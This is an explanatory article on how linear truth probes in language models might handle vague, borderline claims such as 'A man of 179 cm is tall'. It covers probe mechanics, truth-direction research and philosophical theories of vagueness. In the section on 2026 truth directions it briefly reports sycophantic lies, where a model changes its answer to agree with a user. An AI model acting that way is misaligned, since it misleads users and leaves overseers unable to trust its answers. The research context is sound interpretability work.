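# How language model truth probes represent vague and borderline claims

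## Vague claims, borderline cases and truth directions

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores a statement as true or false using the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers build such probes from statements with settled answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Many ordinary claims have no settled answer. For example, "A man of 179 cm is tall" is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong, and measuring the man again will not settle it. How a probe treats such claims is a question for both the philosophy of vagueness, which goes back to the fourth century BC, and the study of truth directions in language models, which developed separately and is a few years old.

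### Vague predicates and the sorites paradox

A vague predicate, such as "tall", "old" or "heap", has clear cases, clear non-cases and unclear cases between them. Philosophers and linguists commonly recognise vague predicates by three features, which Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024) explain using "tall" in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*.

The first is the existence of borderline cases. A borderline case is something to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the relevant facts are known. The last condition matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry describes a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can work out his body mass index and, if that doesn't settle the question, use a weight-for-height chart. Up to this point, he is a borderline case only relative to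 the methods she has tried. If no possible method could settle the question, he is an absolute borderline case, and we may suspect that the problem lies in the word "obese" rather than in the tests. The entry's example for "tall" is a man whose height is 1.8 metres.

The limits of the borderline region are also unclear. If 179 cm is borderline tall and 195 cm is clearly tall, the borderline cases give way to clear ones somewhere in between, but that point is as hard to place as the original boundary. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It complicates the proposal to add a third category between "tall" and "not tall", because that replaces one boundary with two. Crispin Wright regards higher-order vagueness as an illusion, and sceptics cite as evidence that ordinary speakers never talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline",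 as they avoid repeating "million", because the result is confusing, even though it is still meaningful.

The remaining mark is susceptibility to the sorites paradox, usually credited to Eubulides of Miletus and named after the Greek word for a heap. The argument needs a sorites series, a row of cases, each barely different from the next, that runs from a clear case to a clear non-case. Take men's heights from 2,000 mm down to 1,500 mm in steps of one millimetre:

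- A man of 2,000 mm is tall.
- If a man of 2,000 mm is tall, then a man of 1,999 mm is tall.
- If a man of 1,999 mm is tall, then a man of 1,998 mm is tall.
- (and so on, down to) If a man of 1,501 mm is tall, then a man of 1,500 mm is tall.
- Therefore, a man of 1,500 mm is tall.

The argument has five hundred "if" premises, and each looks safe, since a millimetre seems too small a difference to stop a tall man from being tall. Its only rule of inference takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Yet the conclusion is false. A shorter version replaces the five hundred premises with one general claim: for every height n in the series, if a man of n mm is tall, so is a man of n − 1 mm. Wright uses "tolerance" for the property this claim attributes to "tall".

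Rejecting the general claim implies, by ordinary logic, that "tall" has a sharp boundary. If a man of 2,000 mm is tall and a man of 1,500 mm is not, there must be some height n at which a man is tall while a man one millimetre shorter is not. Yet nothing in how people use the word seems to set such a boundary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry puts it, competent users of a vague word apparently "both must, and must not, draw a line in the series". The entry also warns against defining vagueness by the paradox. If the argument contains a mistake, as most theorists think, then vague words only appear to support it, and that appearance is better treated as a symptom of vagueness.

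### Ambiguity, missing information and ignorance

An ambiguous word has several meanings. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. They contrast it with the vague word "tall", which describes a single property but has no specific height at which it starts to apply. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Even when "harmful" means only emotional harm, for example, it is unclear whether some remarks qualify.

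One test for telling ambiguity from vagueness is whether a speaker can remove the unclarity by saying what they meant, while still using the word literally. Someone who says "child" can specify that they meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, but they cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science nonetheless classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings lie very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), unlike the two unrelated readings of "bat". This disagreement seems to be more about labels than about how people use the words. Keeping the two apart is safer for work on truth probes, because an ambiguous sentence can be plainly true on one reading and plainly false on another. A model that settles on one reading is then left with an ordinary factual claim,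 whereas "A man of 179 cm is tall" remains borderline whichever dictionary sense of "tall" is chosen.

"Tall" always means tall for some group, so the same man may be tall in one population and short in another. Specifying the group does not remove the vagueness, because "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" also has borderline cases.

Vagueness also differs from missing information. If nobody has measured the man, "he is tall" may be unsettled both because his height is unknown and because "tall" is vague. Measuring him at 179 cm supplies every relevant fact about his body but can still leave open whether he is tall. In the cognitive science encyclopedia's example, counting Mary's siblings settles whether she has 11 but may not settle whether she has many. Some philosophers describe what remains unsettled as ignorance of where the boundary of "tall" lies. That would be ignorance about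 a word, which no further fact about the man could remove, and it appears to differ from not knowing his height.

In everyday speech, "vague" can also mean unspecific. "He is between 150 and 200 cm in height" is unspecific, but it has exact conditions for being true, so it is not vague in the sense used here. Cremers and Kalvelyte point out that adding a measurement or a comparison can make the vague adjective "tall" precise, as in "6 feet tall" and "taller than Mary".

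### How a linear truth probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its main model, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. One can picture each activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

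Information flows only forwards through the text, so researchers usually take the activation at the statement's last token, which can draw on the whole sentence. It helps if that token is a full stop. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." With the full stop, both sentences end in the same token, so any difference between the two activations must come from what the model computed from the earlier words. Without it, the final tokens are "star" and "planet", and a classifier may just be detecting the different words.

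The next step borrows from neuroscience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing with the practice of training simple classifiers on brain scans to find out what information a brain represents at a given moment, with the difference that every artificial neuron can be recorded exactly. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique with image-recognition networks, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

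score = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights. It has the same length as h, so it defines a direction in the activation space. When the labels are "true" and "false", w is the truth direction, and the probe classifies a statement as true if its score is positive and false if it is negative.

There are several ways to find w. The most direct is to average the activations of all the true statements, average those of all the false ones, and subtract:

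w = (mean of true) − (mean of false)

This is the difference-in-means direction, which points from the mean activation of the false statements to that of the true ones. Setting b = −w·m, where m is the midpoint between the two means, makes the score zero at m. Many researchers instead subtract the average activation from every h beforehand, which makes b unnecessary when the dataset is balanced. The main alternative, logistic regression, adjusts the weights step by step until the probe's outputs fit the training labels as well as possible.

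To turn the score into a number between 0 and 1, the probe applies the sigmoid function:

σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 3 becomes about 0.95, and a score of −3 about 0.05.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the activations of true statements average (5, 2) and those of false statements average (1, 2). Then w = (4, 0), the midpoint is (3, 2), and b = −12. A new statement with activation (3.5, 9) scores 14 − 12 = 2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.88. A statement at (3, 9) scores 0, which becomes 0.5. In both cases the second coordinate is far from the training averages, but it doesn't affect the result because its weight is zero. The same is true of real probes in thousands of dimensions, where off-axis signal, meaning whatever the model encodes at right angles to w, doesn't affect the score. An output of 0.5 marks only the midpoint of this calculation,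 and interpreting it as "half true" or "half confident" requires further argument.

### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) did the most to give truth directions their current form. Earlier that year, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained classifiers on activations to predict whether a statement was true, and Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had shown that these classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". This failure suggested that the classifiers might have learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

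Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner data, using fixed templates to write statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of two numbers. They added negated versions and combinations using "and" and "or", then ran the statements through three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. They also checked that the probes were not just detecting likely text. The largest model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which shows that a negated statement can be likely but false. On some sets of negated statements, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying which were true.

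They then added the truth direction to the model's activations for false statements. If the model uses that direction, this should make it label the statements true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "true" as confidently as it does a true one, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model when trained on city statements and their negations. The logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although the two probes classified statements about equally well.

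These results have held up reasonably well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked them against a baseline that used only the wording of each statement. This baseline reached 97% to 99% accuracy on the two sets of number comparisons, so a high probe score within those sets is very weak evidence that the probe detects truth. The transfer results are stronger evidence, because the baseline fell to 49% when transferred from number comparisons to Spanish translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

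Marks and Tegmark left vague claims out of their curated sets by requiring every statement to be simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous. They wanted to study how models represent truth without also testing how much the models know. The number sets, for example, use comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which have definite answers, unlike "Sixty-one is large". They acknowledged that such data cannot separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Truth might differ from these properties in borderline claims, because a claim that nobody can verify need not be false.

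### Truth directions in 2026

Researchers partly understand why language models develop truth directions. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced one in a one-layer toy model. True statements in its training data tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so distinguishing the two helped the model predict the text. It is less clear how this mechanism would apply to a borderline claim, which a careful writer might assert, deny or avoid.

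The larger dispute has been over whether there is one truth direction or many, and the best answer now seems to be both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that directions of different generality coexist in the same model, from ones that work across every kind of truth to ones that work for a single kind. The tests, run mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, covered definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Probes trained on any one of these five types transferred well to the other four, but they failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC there was about 0.55. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on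 all of them, so a general direction did exist, and the probes trained on one type had not picked it up.

To find both general and narrow truth directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on data from all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated. The first few directions worked across all domains. After removing these and others that several domains shared, they still found directions that were accurate for one type of truth and close to chance on the others. The narrow directions also influenced behaviour more. Pushing a smaller Llama model's activations along most of them made it favour correct answers slightly more, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse at this.

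Other work from 2026 suggests that a single direction captures much of the truth signal but not all of it, and that the direction changes with layer and prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of their main model, a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked the negated versions almost perfectly backwards, a failure that disappeared in the middle layers. They also found that asking the model whether the statement was correct turned the direction for simple facts nearly at right angles to the one found without the question. Vicidomini, working with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, found that a single direction came close to a full linear probe on familiar facts (0.94 against 0.99) but fell far behind on a mixture of harder material (0.64 against 0.84). In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) probed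 three small models for whether their own answers were right, and got AUROCs 0.05 to 0.10 higher from small non-linear probes than from the best linear one.

"The truth direction" is shorthand for a direction found at a particular layer, with a particular prompt and set of statements. Ying and colleagues tested five types of statement, which did not include vague claims, and filtered out ambiguous examples by hand. Their ethical statements describe behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong, which also favours clear cases. A probe built this way will still return a number for "A man of 179 cm is tall", but its training labels don't determine what that number should be.

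Philosophers have proposed three accounts of what the number would have to capture. The claim may be neither true nor false (a truth-value gap). It may be true to a degree, between 0 for plainly false and 1 for plainly true. Or there may be a sharp line between tall and not tall that nobody can locate, in which case the claim is simply true or false.

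## The view that vague words have sharp but unknown boundaries

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location nobody can know. On this view, when competent speakers hesitate or disagree about whether a man of 179 cm is tall, they do so because there is a fact they don't know.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held this view in the third century BC, and its best-known modern defenders are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, holds that every borderline claim has a truth value that we cannot find out. A review of Sorensen's 2001 book *Vagueness and Contradiction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example of the view's odd consequences, that there was a first second at which Buddha became a fat man.

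In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, MacFarlane (2019) separates three claims that are usually made together: that every statement is either true or false (bivalence), that vague words have boundaries nobody can know, and that we are ignorant of these boundaries because knowledge needs a margin for error. Separating them is useful because an argument for one may not support the others.

### The case for hidden boundaries

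Epistemicists answer the sorites paradox by saying that one of its premises is false. Suppose that 1,800 mm is the lowest height at which a man is tall. Of the five hundred "if" premises that lead from 2,000 mm down to 1,500 mm, 499 are then true and one is false, namely "If a man of 1,800 mm is tall, then a man of 1,799 mm is tall." The argument fails because of that false premise, so the rules of logic don't need to be revised.

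The same answer explains why every premise seems true. If the boundary is equally likely to fall at any of 100 neighbouring millimetres, each premise in that stretch has a 99% chance of being true, even though exactly one of them is false. According to the epistemicist diagnosis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, we mistakenly round each premise's small chance of being false down to zero.

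Rival views give up some part of classical logic. If claims can be true to a degree, the usual rules make "Donald is bald and Donald is not bald" half true when "Donald is bald" is half true, even though it looks like a contradiction. Supervaluationists count a claim as true only if it is true on every admissible way of making its words exact. They keep the theorems of classical logic but must restrict some methods of proof, including reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction from it. Williamson thinks classical logic has been so successful elsewhere that we should keep it even if there are objections we cannot answer.

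He also has a more direct argument for bivalence, which Wright (1994) reconstructs and criticises in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. It relies on the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes them, so "A man of 179 cm is tall" is true if and only if a man of 179 cm is tall. If neither this sentence nor its negation is true, then a man of 179 cm is not tall, because the sentence is not true, and it is not the case that he is not tall, because the negation is not true. That is a contradiction, so one of the two sentences must be true.

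Wright replies that someone who believes in truth-value gaps can accept a weaker form of the principle. If either side is true, so is the other, but the two sides need not match when the sentence falls into a gap. In that case, "It is true that he is tall" is false, while "He is tall" is neither true nor false. This blocks the inference from "It is not true that he is tall" to "He is not tall", so the contradiction no longer follows.

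This is one source of the charge that Williamson begs the question. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, observe that his defence relies heavily on the failure of rival solutions, and that critics regard some of his main arguments against them as question-begging. The charge seems fair here, since the proof needs the strong form of the principle, which gap theorists have already rejected. But rejecting it forces them to treat "He is tall" and "It is true that he is tall" as different thoughts, when they look like two ways of expressing the same one.

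Sorensen's best-known argument for sharp boundaries concerns two clones. They start out short and grow at the same rate, but one starts growing slightly earlier. It seems that whoever starts first must become tall first, so at some moment the first clone is tall and the second is not. We can make the head start, and therefore the difference in their heights, as small as we like, so "tall" must have an exact threshold.

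Wright objects to the idea that starting first means finishing first. The idea holds for emptying a bowl of water, because "contains no water" is exact. "Has started growing" is also exact, since it applies to a clone as soon as he is taller than he was. But "has become tall" is much less exact, so a tiny head start may make no difference to when he definitely counts as tall. If Wright's objection is correct, the argument succeeds only if we already accept that becoming tall happens at an exact moment.

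The main remaining reasons to believe in hidden boundaries are that the view is simple and that the alternatives have problems. These are respectable reasons, but they don't explain why we can't know where a boundary in our own language lies.

### The margin for error

Williamson's explanation starts from the idea that knowledge requires reliability. Suppose that men of 180 cm and over are tall and men of 179 cm and under are not. Anna judges heights by eye and cannot reliably tell 179 cm from 180 cm. She correctly judges that a man of 180 cm is tall, but she would have made the same judgment about a man of 179 cm and been wrong. She was right by luck, so she did not know that the 180 cm man was tall.

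Put generally, Anna knows that a man of a given height is tall only if a man one centimetre shorter is tall too. Writing T(h) for "a man of h cm is tall" and K for "Anna knows that", the margin-for-error principle is:

K[T(h)] → T(h − 1)

It follows that Anna cannot know where the boundary is:

1. Suppose she knows that a man of 180 cm is tall and a man of 179 cm is not.
2. Then she knows that a man of 180 cm is tall.
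3. By the principle, a man of 179 cm is tall.
4. But people can know only what is true, so by step 1 a man of 179 cm is not tall.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition is false. The shortest man Anna can know to be tall is 181 cm, and by the same reasoning in the other direction, the tallest man she can know not to be tall is 178 cm. Men of 179 and 180 cm are her borderline cases, because she cannot know whether they are tall. If her margin were five centimetres, her borderline cases would run from 175 to 184 cm.

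The principle resembles a sorites premise but doesn't lead to a paradox. If Anna knows that a man of 181 cm is tall, the principle implies that a man of 180 cm is tall. It doesn't imply that Anna knows this, so we can't apply it again. The principle also gives epistemicists an account of higher-order vagueness, the unclarity about where the borderline cases begin. Knowing that one knows requires a second margin, so Anna may know that a man of 181 cm is tall without being in a position to know that she knows it.

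This explains only why Anna cannot find the boundary by eye. Wright makes the point with a row of garden canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. Nobody can pick out by eye the first cane that is at least six feet long, but anyone can find it with a tape measure. But Anna can measure a man at exactly 180 cm and still not know whether he is tall.

Williamson therefore needs a margin for error in language as well as in eyesight. *Epistemicism and modality* (Yli-Vakkuri, 2016) explains this with John Hawthorne's term "semantic plasticity", meaning that the boundary of a vague word would have been slightly different if people had used the word slightly differently. Suppose a few more speakers had reserved "tall" for men well above average, and this had moved the boundary to 181 cm. Anna would not have noticed and would still have said "A man of 180 cm is tall", but her sentence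 would have been false. Her actual judgment is again correct by luck, although she has made no mistake about the man's height.

This version is much better suited to vagueness, but its details are in dispute. Magidor and Kearns (2008) argue in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety* that even if sharp cut-offs exist, Williamson's explanation of why we cannot know them is unsatisfactory. Yli-Vakkuri, who is sympathetic to Williamson, described the problems that critics had raised since 2006 as apparently serious and unanswered, and presented his own work as only a start on answering them. Wright's simpler worry is that we have no idea what would even justify a belief that the boundary lies at 180 cm and not 181 cm. Williamson's argument doesn't address this, because it relies on the fact that knowledge must be true, and a justified belief can be false.

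Sorensen and Williamson, the two leading defenders of hidden boundaries, disagree about why the boundaries are hidden. Sorensen holds that a borderline claim is true or false, but that nothing in the world makes it so, which leaves an investigator nothing to find. To show that a truth can lack anything that makes it true, he uses a card described in a *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"*. Each side of the card reads "The sentence on the other side of this card is false". If both sentences have truth values, one must be true and the other false, but anything that could make the first true could equally make the second true. Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, rejected this alternative and replied that Sorensen's criticisms of Williamson's explanation targeted the wrong margin principles.

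### Whether use could fix an exact boundary

The most serious objection is that nothing in our use of "tall" seems able to fix an exact boundary. Words get their meanings from what people do with them, and people use "tall" loosely. Wright asks what in our habits, our intentions or the causes of our speech could set the lower limit at exactly 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches (about 178.9 cm). He concludes that epistemicists offer "a kind of semantic mysticism".

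A word can have a meaning that its users don't fully understand. People used "water" competently before anyone knew what water is made of. But Wright points out that they intended the word to refer to a certain substance and left investigators to discover what it was. Nobody who calls a man tall intends to leave the boundary of "tall" for investigators to discover, and nobody knows what such an investigation would look like.

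Williamson replies that meaning can depend on use without anyone being able to trace how. On his view, the boundary of "tall" depends on how a great many speakers are disposed to use the word, and nobody can survey all those dispositions or write down how they combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Vagueness* entry compares this to long-range weather forecasting, where a butterfly in Tokyo may affect whether a tornado forms in Kansas. We can't work out next month's weather from today's air movements, but we don't conclude that there will be no definite weather.

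This is a good answer to anyone who demands a formula for getting from use to boundaries, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that there is a boundary to calculate. The claim that meaning depends on use implies only that two communities that use "tall" in exactly the same way, in the same surroundings, would mean the same by it. That would be just as true if neither community gave "tall" an exact boundary. We also get to see how the weather turns out, whereas nobody will ever observe where "tall" begins. The *Sorites Paradox* entry adds that we could not recognise the right formula even if we found it, because we could check it only by seeing whether it gave the right boundaries.

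Williamson can settle the remaining cases with a default rule that a claim is false if nothing makes it true. He accepts the consequences even for invented words. Suppose we stipulate that "dommal" applies to all dogs and to nothing that isn't a mammal, and then say no more. Most people would say we haven't settled whether a cat is a dommal, but Williamson holds that it isn't. Wright compares this to a hiring committee that decides to interview Jones and not to interview anyone without a PhD, and then adjourns. It would be strange to conclude that Dr Smith has already missed out on an interview. The default rule gives words exact boundaries, but it seems to do so by treating undecided questions as if the answer were no.

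MacFarlane argues that the objection from use is not decisive, because it also applies to most other theories. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, there must still be a shortest man of whom "tall" is true, and if truth comes in degrees, there must still be a shortest man who is tall to degree 1. These boundaries are just as hard to find in our use of the word, so a theorist who accepts them has little reason to object to Williamson's.

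MacFarlane himself rejects all of them. He argues that a speaker who describes George as tall intends her listeners to recognise what she is telling them. She rarely has an exact height in mind, so they cannot be trying to work one out, and a threshold that nobody in the conversation knows adds nothing to what she communicates. This seems a stronger objection than incredulity, though it depends on the claim that speakers can change what counts as "tall" from one conversation to the next. Delia Graff Fara's version of epistemicism allows for such shifts, with a sharp boundary that moves as speakers' interests change.

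### A cut-off with uncertainty about its location

If vague words have sharp boundaries, we should be able to be uncertain about where those boundaries are, but some philosophers doubt that we can. Nicholas Smith holds that we cannot even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, and Hartry Field holds that a rational man cannot fear he has just passed the threshold of being old. Epistemicists reply that someone who bets against every candidate threshold for "old" must lose one of the bets, since he becomes old at some point, so he should give each candidate some small probability. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a critic who denies that there is a threshold will also deny that any particular bet loses.

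Stephen Schiffer thinks that borderline cases call for a different kind of partial belief. Suppose Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, and we are 50% confident of each. If the two are independent, ordinary probability theory puts our confidence that he is both at 25%. Schiffer holds that it should be 50%, the same as our confidence in each. Epistemicists, who treat vagueness as ignorance, can keep the ordinary calculation. Nicolao Bonini and colleagues read their experiments on ordinary speakers as support for the epistemicist view.

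A language model organised on epistemicist lines would treat "tall" as having one definite cut-off, c, and would spread its credence (its confidence that something is true) over the possible values of c. Its credence that a man of height h is tall would be the probability that the cut-off is no higher than h:

credence that a man of h cm is tall = P(c ≤ h)

If the model assigned equal probability to every boundary for "tall" between 175 and 185 cm, its credence that a man is tall would be 0.4 at 179 cm, 0.5 at 180 cm and 0.9 at 184 cm. The credence rises smoothly even though each claim is wholly true or wholly false, so a gradual curve is compatible with a sharp boundary. For any one man, the credences for "tall" and "not tall" would add up to 1, and "tall and not tall" would get 0. If the model learned that a man of 179 cm is tall, it would have to become certain that a man of 180 cm is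 tall.

The model would need the assumption that a single cut-off, c, exists, and credences about its location that obey the ordinary rules of probability. It would not need to store the value of c, because on Williamson's account a whole community's use of a word fixes the boundary, and competent speakers don't know where it is. The height at which a truth probe's score crosses zero would not be c, since that height depends on how the researcher trained the probe.

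## The view that borderline claims are neither true nor false, or both

Epistemicists say that one of the possible cut-offs for "tall" is correct and that nobody can know which. Supervaluationists say that none of these cut-offs is the correct one, because the meaning of "tall" isn't precise enough to determine one. A claim that is true on some cut-offs and false on others, such as "A man of 179 cm is tall", is then neither true nor false.

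The best-known statement of the view is Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), which describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Fine illustrates this with an invented word, "nice", whose only rules are that every whole number above 15 is nice and no number below 13 is. He thinks someone who wonders whether 14 is nice isn't ignorant of anything, because there is no further rule to discover. The question has no answer yet, though we could give it one by adding to the rules. Williamson holds that a cat is not a "dommal", another invented word with an incomplete definition, so he would presumably say that 14 is not nice.

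### Three men and three cut-offs

A precisification is one admissible way of making a vague word exact. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, imagine that "tall" has only three, which set the lowest height of a tall man at 177, 180 and 182 cm. They apply these to three men:

| Height | Cut-off at 177 | Cut-off at 180 | Cut-off at 182 | "He is tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
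| 185 cm | tall | tall | tall | true |
| 179 cm | tall | not tall | not tall | neither |
| 170 cm | not tall | not tall | not tall | false |

A supervaluationist counts a claim as true if it is true on every precisification, and false if it is false on every precisification. For the man of 179 cm, "He is tall" is true on one precisification and false on the other two, so it falls into a truth-value gap. "He is not tall" also falls into a gap, because it is false on the first precisification and true on the other two.

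"He is tall or he is not tall" is still true of him. The first half is true with the cut-off at 177 cm, and the second half is true with either of the other cut-offs, so the whole sentence is true on all three. "He is tall and he is not tall" is false on every precisification, so it is false. Fine compares this to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish. "John went to the bank" is true on one reading and false on the other, but "Either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both.

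The claim that "tall" has a cut-off works like the "or" sentence. Each precisification sets a lowest height at which a man is tall, so it is true that some height is the cut-off. But "The cut-off is 180 cm" is true on only one precisification, so it is not true overall, and the same goes for 177 cm, 182 cm and every other height.

This gives supervaluationists their answer to the sorites paradox. Going from 185 cm down to 170 cm in one-centimetre steps takes fifteen "if" premises. Twelve of them are true on every precisification. The other three, which lead from 182 to 181, from 180 to 179 and from 177 to 176, are each false on one precisification and true on the other two, so they are neither true nor false. None of the fifteen is false, yet the general claim that a man one centimetre shorter than a tall man is always tall is false, because every precisification contains an exception to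 it. An epistemicist would say that exactly one of the fifteen is false.

A false generalisation with no false instance is hard to accept, and so is a true "or" sentence with no true half. Supervaluationists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, by separating two claims:

- It is true that some height is the cut-off.
- There is some height of which it is true that it is the cut-off.

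Supervaluationists accept that "some height is the cut-off for 'tall'" is true, but deny that there is a height of which it is true that it is the cut-off. They say that only the second claim would give "tall" a sharp boundary. This is consistent, but it means we can no longer take "some height is the cut-off" to imply that there is a height to be found. Rosanna Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) argues that this consequence is acceptable because the theory as a whole does better than its rivals. Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003) calls the book the first book-length defence of supervaluationism and finds the view's appeal easy to understand, since the alternatives seem to offer either mysterious hidden boundaries or a radical change in how we reason.

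### Adding a third value

A more obvious way to make room for the man of 179 cm is to add a third value to "true" and "false" and work out compound sentences from tables, as in ordinary logic. Most philosophers who take this route use the strong tables of the logician Stephen Kleene. Writing 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for the middle value, they are:

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ |
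| 0 | 1 |

| A and B | B = 1 | B = ½ | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A = 1** | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| **A = ½** | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| **A = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| A or B | B = 1 | B = ½ | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A = ½** | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **A = 0** | 1 | ½ | 0 |

"Not" subtracts the value from 1, "and" takes the lower of the two values, and "or" takes the higher. A compound therefore gets a definite value whenever one part is enough to settle it. For example, an "and" sentence with one false part is false whatever the other part is.

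For the man of 179 cm, "He is tall" and "He is not tall" both have the value ½. An "or" claim takes the higher value of its two parts, so "He is tall or he is not tall" also gets ½ and is no longer true. "He is tall and he is not tall" gets ½ too, so it is no longer false.

Giving up "tall or not tall" may not be a serious problem, since even Fine, who defends the sentence, grants that it seems wrong of borderline cases. His stronger argument is that no set of three-valued truth tables could be right. He imagines a blob of colour that is on the border between pink and red and is also borderline small. "The blob is pink", "The blob is red" and "The blob is small" all have the middle value. "The blob is pink and small" should have it too, but "The blob is pink and red" should be false, since nothing is both. A truth table for "and" must give these two sentences the same value, because both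 parts of each sentence have the middle value.

Fine calls such links between borderline claims penumbral connections. They also hold between claims that use the same word. If two men are borderline tall, one 179 cm and the other 178 cm, then "The shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" should be false wherever we draw the line. Supervaluationism makes it false, but the strong Kleene tables give it ½. This seems worse than failing to make "tall or not tall" true, because a competent speaker can reject the sentence without any view about where tallness begins.

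Conditionals also cause problems for three-valued logic. Alxatib and Pelletier point out that its defenders must decide whether "if p then p" is true when p has the middle value. If that conditional is not true, an obvious logical truth fails. If it is true, then "if p then not-p" is normally true too, because p and not-p both have the middle value.

### Both true and false

Subvaluationists use the same three precisifications, but count a claim as true if it is true on at least one of them and as false if it is false on at least one. The man of 185 cm is still simply tall and the man of 170 cm is still simply not tall, but "A man of 179 cm is tall" is now both true and false rather than neither. Philosophers call this a truth-value glut. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published the underlying logic in 1948, ten years before the first supervaluationist treatment of vagueness, and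 Dominic Hyde revived it in the 1990s.

A subvaluationist accepts both "He is tall" and "He is not tall" of the third man, but rejects "He is tall and he is not tall". No single precisification makes him both, so the combined sentence is false and not true. Subvaluationists therefore give up the usual assumption that joining two true sentences with "and" produces another true sentence.

The Logic of Paradox, or LP, uses the strong Kleene tables but interprets ½ as "both true and false", and it counts anything with that value as true. If a man is borderline tall, "He is tall and he is not tall" has the value ½, so it is true as well as false. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, defends this result and observes that its opponents seldom argue against it. Fine dismisses it in a sentence, and Keefe appeals to its absurdity. Experiments by Ripley and by Alxatib and Pelletier have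 tested whether ordinary speakers find it absurd.

Fine suspects that the dispute between gaps and gluts may be purely verbal. A glut theorist can say "true and not false" wherever a gap theorist says "true", and the two then agree about all three men. He still prefers gaps, because he thinks that making a word more precise should never make a true sentence untrue. If "A man of 179 cm is tall" were already true, choosing 180 cm as the cut-off would make it untrue. On the gap view, the sentence had no truth value before, and the cut-off only gives it one.

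### Strict and tolerant truth

The views so far all reject some premise of the sorites argument or some familiar rule for reasoning from it. In *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2012) wanted to keep both the premises and the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Their proposal begins with a speaker, John, who draws the best line he can between tall and not tall. He then judges individual men and may adjust the line slightly. He may call a man tall who fell just below the original line, because that man looks no different from one who fell just above it.

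Suppose that John draws the line for "tall" at 180 cm and can't see a height difference of one centimetre. A man is tolerantly tall if at least one man who looks the same height to John is at least 180 cm. He is strictly tall if every man who looks the same height is at least 180 cm. Tolerant tallness therefore starts at 179 cm, because a man of that height looks the same as a man of 180 cm. Strict tallness starts at 181 cm, because a man of 180 cm looks the same as a man of 179 cm, who is below the line.

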